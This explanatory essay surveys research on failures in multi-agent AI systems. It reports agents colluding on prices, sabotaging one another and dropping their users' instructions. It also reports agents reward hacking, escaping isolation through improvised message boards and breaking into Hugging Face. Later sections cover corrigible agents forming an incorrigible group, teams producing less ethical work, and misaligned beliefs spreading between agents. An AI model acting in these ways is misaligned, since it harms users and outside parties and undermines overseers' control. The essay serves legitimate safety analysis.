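With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% accuracy across four models and two benchmarks, while debate, the best team design, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the gap nearly disappeared, at 42.6% to 42.3%. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela say that cap was too low for any useful reasoning.

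They also compared results question by question, which allows a rough estimate of how many failures a team and a single agent share. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and a team whose agents worked in sequence, the counts were:

| | Team right | Team wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent right | 265 | 124 |
| Single agent wrong | 72 | 714 |

The team got 838 questions wrong, and the single agent also failed on 714 (85%) of those. For the open model Qwen3-30B, the proportion was 89%. Most of the team's failures on these questions would therefore have happened with a single agent too.

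The remaining 11% to 15% could overcount or undercount interaction failures. Some of the disagreements could be chance, since two attempts by the same system may differ. The figure also leaves out any question that the team got wrong because of a bad handover and the single agent got wrong for some other reason. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the team failed, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer. These look like handover problems, although the single agent lost a correct answer in the same way in 9 of the 72 cases where only it failed.

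The exception appeared when Tran and Kiela damaged the context on purpose by replacing randomly chosen tokens with others from the model's vocabulary. The single agent was still ahead with 30% of tokens replaced, but the team was clearly better at 70%. Masking a large share of the tokens had a similar effect, while deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the team a lead. Like Cognition's experience with its reviewer, this suggests that a second agent helps most when the first can no longer use its context well. However, random word replacement is a crude stand-in for hours of accumulated work.

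### Can investigators blame one agent?

Another way to count single-agent failures would be to find the agent responsible for each failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest action by a single agent that, if replaced with a correct one, would have let the run succeed. Their best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

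Newer models may do better, but greater accuracy won't fix a problem with the definition itself. In the photo-renaming example, the planner could have prevented the fault by mentioning duplicates, the coder by thinking of them unprompted, and the reviewer by testing for them. Blaming the planner because it acted first is only a convention. And if two separate errors would each have ruined the program, no single correction rescues the run, so by this definition nobody is to blame.

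A successful correction also doesn't show that the agent was unreliable, because correcting one step can repair either an individual mistake or an interaction failure. The Flappy Bird clone would have worked if the agent drawing the bird had asked what the background looked like, but nobody had told it to ask. In many of the GitHub failures that Li and colleagues collected, the fault lay in tools or infrastructure, so a method that always attributes failure to an agent will get these cases wrong.

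### Do better models work together better?

Yan expects agents to become good at working together as they get smarter. "It actually requires being very intelligent to be good at collaborating with other people," Yan said in a session reported by jxnl.co. Yan's reason is that a collaborator has to keep track of what others know. If that is right, many of today's coordination failures will fade even if no one studies them.

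*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of several generations of Anthropic's models on a shared project. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. The researchers counted the pull requests each swarm merged into the main version of the game and measured code sharing, meaning how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

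The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, coordinated badly. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. The share they merged also fell steeply as the swarm grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, shared a fair amount of code and still merged most of it.

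Anthropic's researchers tried assigning roles to the agents and appointing one as chief executive to give out the work, but neither made much difference. This is evidence against the idea that these swarms lack only a clear hierarchy, although changing a prompt is a weak form of redesign. Cognition's rule that only one agent writes would be a stronger redesign, but the researchers did not test it.

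The change between generations is large enough to undermine any claim that the 2025 failure rates are permanent. But Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", and the results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview support that caution, because an agent that avoids conflicts by avoiding other agents has not learned to collaborate. All the games, including Sonnet 5's, ran at the wrong speed and had baffling interfaces, so a high merge rate did not mean a good product. Because no agent attempted the same game alone, it's impossible to tell how much of this was due to the swarm and how much to the models' poor taste in games, which Anthropic blames.

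Training for teamwork may matter more than general ability. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that agents trained to work with others will replace systems coordinated by elaborate prompts. Cognition reached a similar view after its small model failed to ask for help at the right moments. Sonnet 5's result is compatible with this view, but Anthropic doesn't say what caused it, so the model's greater general ability could equally be the explanation.

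## Is there evidence of failures that arise only when agents interact?

Besides the fantasy games, Anthropic's 2026 work describes four experiments in which each agent's result depended on what the others did.

### Four experiments

One experiment uses a design from human psychology called the hidden profile. Four agents choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, and the decisive facts are divided among them so that each agent knows something the others don't. The agents talk and then vote. In 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models 17% to 36%. Deciding by a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

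A sceptic can object that Anthropic caused the failure by splitting the file. Giving every agent the whole file would fix the problem inside one company, but not when the agents serve different owners with secrets to keep. Anthropic also argues that no simple instruction will help, because agents that trust a lone dissenter more readily are easier to lie to. Its own data weaken this argument slightly, because one model, Mythos 5, was both more open to dissent and harder to fool. It again did best in a companion test where one of four sources sometimes lied.

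In the job-queue experiment, agents had to get work through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Sending so many requests makes some sense for each agent if the others are doing the same. But network engineers dealt with this kind of congestion decades ago by limiting how often each machine may retry.

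The agents were also copies of one another, which makes it more likely that many will do the same thing at once. When 30 agents started a project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

The pricing game had between three and eight sellers with the same wholesale cost, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the sellers began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote, "A price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

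Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition between sellers with equal costs also produces equal prices, close to cost. The case for collusion depends on how far above cost the prices settled, and Anthropic gives no figure for the version without a private channel. Human sellers and simple pricing algorithms can collude this way too, so the result isn't unique to language models.

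In the last experiment, based on something it had seen in real use, Anthropic had three agents rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Agents on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work and locked one another out. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, ended by force or never settled.

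The obvious objection is that people gave the agents contradictory orders, and that a rule about who may change the program would have prevented the fight. The fight is an interaction failure but a poor example of an emergent one, since sabotaging another agent is misbehavior by any standard. Even the truces failed some users, because in several Mythos 5 episodes the agents held a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers dropped their users' instructions.

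The table shows how each experiment fares on the four tests for telling the readings apart.

| Experiment | One agent instead | Newer models | Repair | Agents did as told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profile | Failure almost vanishes | Large gain, only in Mythos 5 | None tried | Yes |
| Job queue | Not tried | No comparison | None tried | Yes |
| Pricing | Doesn't apply | No comparison | Price matching survived the loss of private messages | Yes |
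| Incompatible orders | Not tried | Large gain in Mythos 5 | None tried | Yes, but with sabotage nobody ordered |

The one-agent test doesn't apply to pricing because one agent running every shop would also charge high prices. The harm is the loss of competition, and competition needs at least two sellers.

Anthropic replies to sceptics that nothing suggests the failures are permanent, "but nothing suggests they will fix themselves, either". The second claim looks too strong for the two experiments that compared models, where Mythos 5 did far better than the oldest models. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the gain came from greater general ability or specific training. Anthropic also thinks part of the solution lies outside the model. People have reputations, courts and peer review to catch misplaced trust, and agents so far have no equivalent.

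### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages through an internal software server. Hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined. The agents that joined recognised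 that the attack was out of bounds. Their reasoning mentioned the value of the information to the group and a general wish to help their "peers".

The agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI would grade their work. Within hours of the board's start, they had a trick that produced the right answer to any task, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. No such grader existed, so they could have submitted the answers and got full marks. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats one agent passing this mistaken belief to its successor as cultural transmission. But the belief came from reading a published paper about the test, so a lone agent could have made the same mistake.

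The group did some things that no single agent could have done. An agent that submits its work is shut down and never learns how the grading went. On the board, agents recruited others to end their runs early and send back information about the grader. One hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but agreed after its peers told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have matched the group's progress.

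Their evidence has limits. They had six days on site, and to read the transcripts they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They also had almost no transcripts from non-participating agents for comparison, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts for signs of the intrusion or of contact with the board.

### Did the group go wrong, or its members?

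Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reads the incident as evidence that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group. Agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were doing it, and they used methods that other agents had shared. Anderson also argues that if one copy of a model misbehaves in some situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to misbehave too, so a large group could suddenly start misbehaving even if no agent had a lasting bad goal. Anderson therefore wants a different model, ideally from another model family, to monitor the agents.

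In Anderson's clearest example, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude in 2025 to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude subagents. Each subagent could behave acceptably on its own piece while the campaign as a whole did harm. But people designed this arrangement, so it shows a gap in monitoring rather than a group of agents going wrong by itself.

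The rival reading is that each OpenAI agent was already gaming its test, and the board only brought them together. OpenAI's technical report calls the behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Anderson accepts that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

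Events in May help distinguish between the two readings. On 8 May, a single agent stuck on a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete offline tried to break through to the internet and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, partly by using information they had exchanged on an earlier message board. So an agent would try to break the rules on its own, but sharing information helped others break out.

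More agents don't always bring more ability. In an Anthropic test, a coordinated swarm found about as many security flaws per token as independent agents did, counting only flaws in the code that both had been told to search. Anderson thinks coordination helps more in real attacks, because one agent can use another's discovery to decide where to look.

OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these tests and was using models with reduced refusals of cyberattack requests. Because OpenAI had removed some of its agents' safeguards, the incident is weak evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe group. It is also hard to infer from it how the same models would behave in ordinary products. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its production set-up and instructions cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This favours the engineering view, although OpenAI doesn't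 say whether the agents in those tests could receive messages from peers that had already broken the rules.

An earlier repair had failed. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline, and the next day it switched to a fresh one, which erased the old messages. By 8 July agents had built a new board using a different method. The interaction reading predicts this kind of recurrence. But the people leading the response hadn't understood that agents were talking to one another, so they had fixed a security hole and did not address the communication problem.

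### What training for teamwork does

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to subagents and exchange information through an official tool. It believes that this behaviour carried over to situations without the tool, and that training then rewarded some of the improvised communication. During one of the training runs for the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. According to Anderson, OpenAI also thinks that subagent training was an important reason agents deferred to one another.

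This complicates Epoch AI and Cognition's shared hope that training will fix coordination failures. An agent that readily accepts work from other agents is a better subagent, but it is also easier to recruit for something it shouldn't do.

Training agents to resist one another can also cause problems. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training for business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both kinds of training out of Opus 4.8.

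### Can agents that accept correction form a group that doesn't?

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group. In their model, each agent can act immediately, wait for human approval or switch itself off. An agent counts as individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the others are off.

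In an earlier version, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the idea with two countries whose AI systems both detect a cyber threat. The table gives one system's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| This system | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the other system off, a system gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each is corrigible alone. But a system that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. If both expect this, both act, and neither can do better by switching alone. Both waiting is also stable and gives each system 6, so this failure is avoidable, and a credible assurance between the two countries would prevent it.

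Competition isn't essential to the result. Agrawal and colleagues also study agents that all receive the same payoff but are unsure what it will be. If an agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits for approval when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

where β measures how error-prone the human overseer is. Take μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 1. The limit is 2, so the agent waits. Now suppose that its action is worth an extra 2 for certain whenever a second agent also acts. If the second agent acts, the expected value rises to 3, which is over the limit, and the first agent stops waiting. When the values of the two actions simply add up, this can't happen, and corrigible agents do form a corrigible group. Agrawal and colleagues call that case "knife-edge", because small departures from it can break the guarantee.

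The proof concerns idealised agents that calculate expected values and know one another's beliefs. It rules out a general guarantee that a group of individually safe agents will be safe, but it can't show how often groups of language models would fail this way.

### Do groups behave worse than their members?

The best controlled evidence comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten were consulting tasks, such as advising on how to raise a bank's profits from loans, based on situations where US regulators had taken action against real companies. The other two were software tasks, one of them a news recommender that got more views if it promoted misinformation.

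With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, ethics meant following principles drawn from Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in those tasks. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' work less ethical, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

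The transcripts suggest how this happens. Agents given a narrow job, such as making financial projections, did it without considering the wider harm. Agents that raised concerns were left off later emails. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation. A single agent working alone had the whole problem in its context, and it always reasoned about the ethics in the consulting tasks.

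This passes the one-agent test, and some of the agents did nothing worse than their assigned work, so it is close to an emergent failure. It does less well on the test of better models. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a hospital treatment task, though it didn't shrink in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no comparable overall gap for the GPT models they tried, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone.

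### Does bad behaviour spread?

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could convert others to a cause unrelated to their work. They put six agents on a coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. They had refined that agent's instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

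The harmful beliefs generally spread less well than the benign ones. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, the belief usually spread no further. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

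For now, an ordinary repair works in this case. The result may not carry over to Hugging Face, where the ideas that spread helped agents with a goal they already had, whereas a passion for whales doesn't help an agent finish a coding task. Anderson suggests that the ideas likely to spread in real swarms may be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Another reason for caution is that *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that every model it tested could carry a harmful aim from one session to the next after being given that aim in its instructions.

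### Which of these cases bear on systemic risk?

In the hidden-profile groups, the fight over the program and Shen and colleagues' consultancies, teams failed at their own work. A bad decision by four agents can do damage, and a harmful business plan can hurt people if someone carries it out, but nothing in these experiments makes the failure spread to other teams.

The job queue and the pricing game are closer to systemic risk, because the damage falls on a shared resource or a whole market. Sellers need only see each other's prices to match them, so price matching could appear in many markets at once if sellers relied on similar models. Both experiments were small and artificial, and neither measures how likely this is.

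The Hugging Face incident is the only case here in which a failure among agents spread to an outside company before anyone stopped it. Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had locked the agents out, and many of them, including the main coordinators, had stopped running, probably for an unrelated reason. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The damage was limited to a few organisations, and all the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was happening. If the agents had belonged to hundreds of companies, no single company could have shut them all down.
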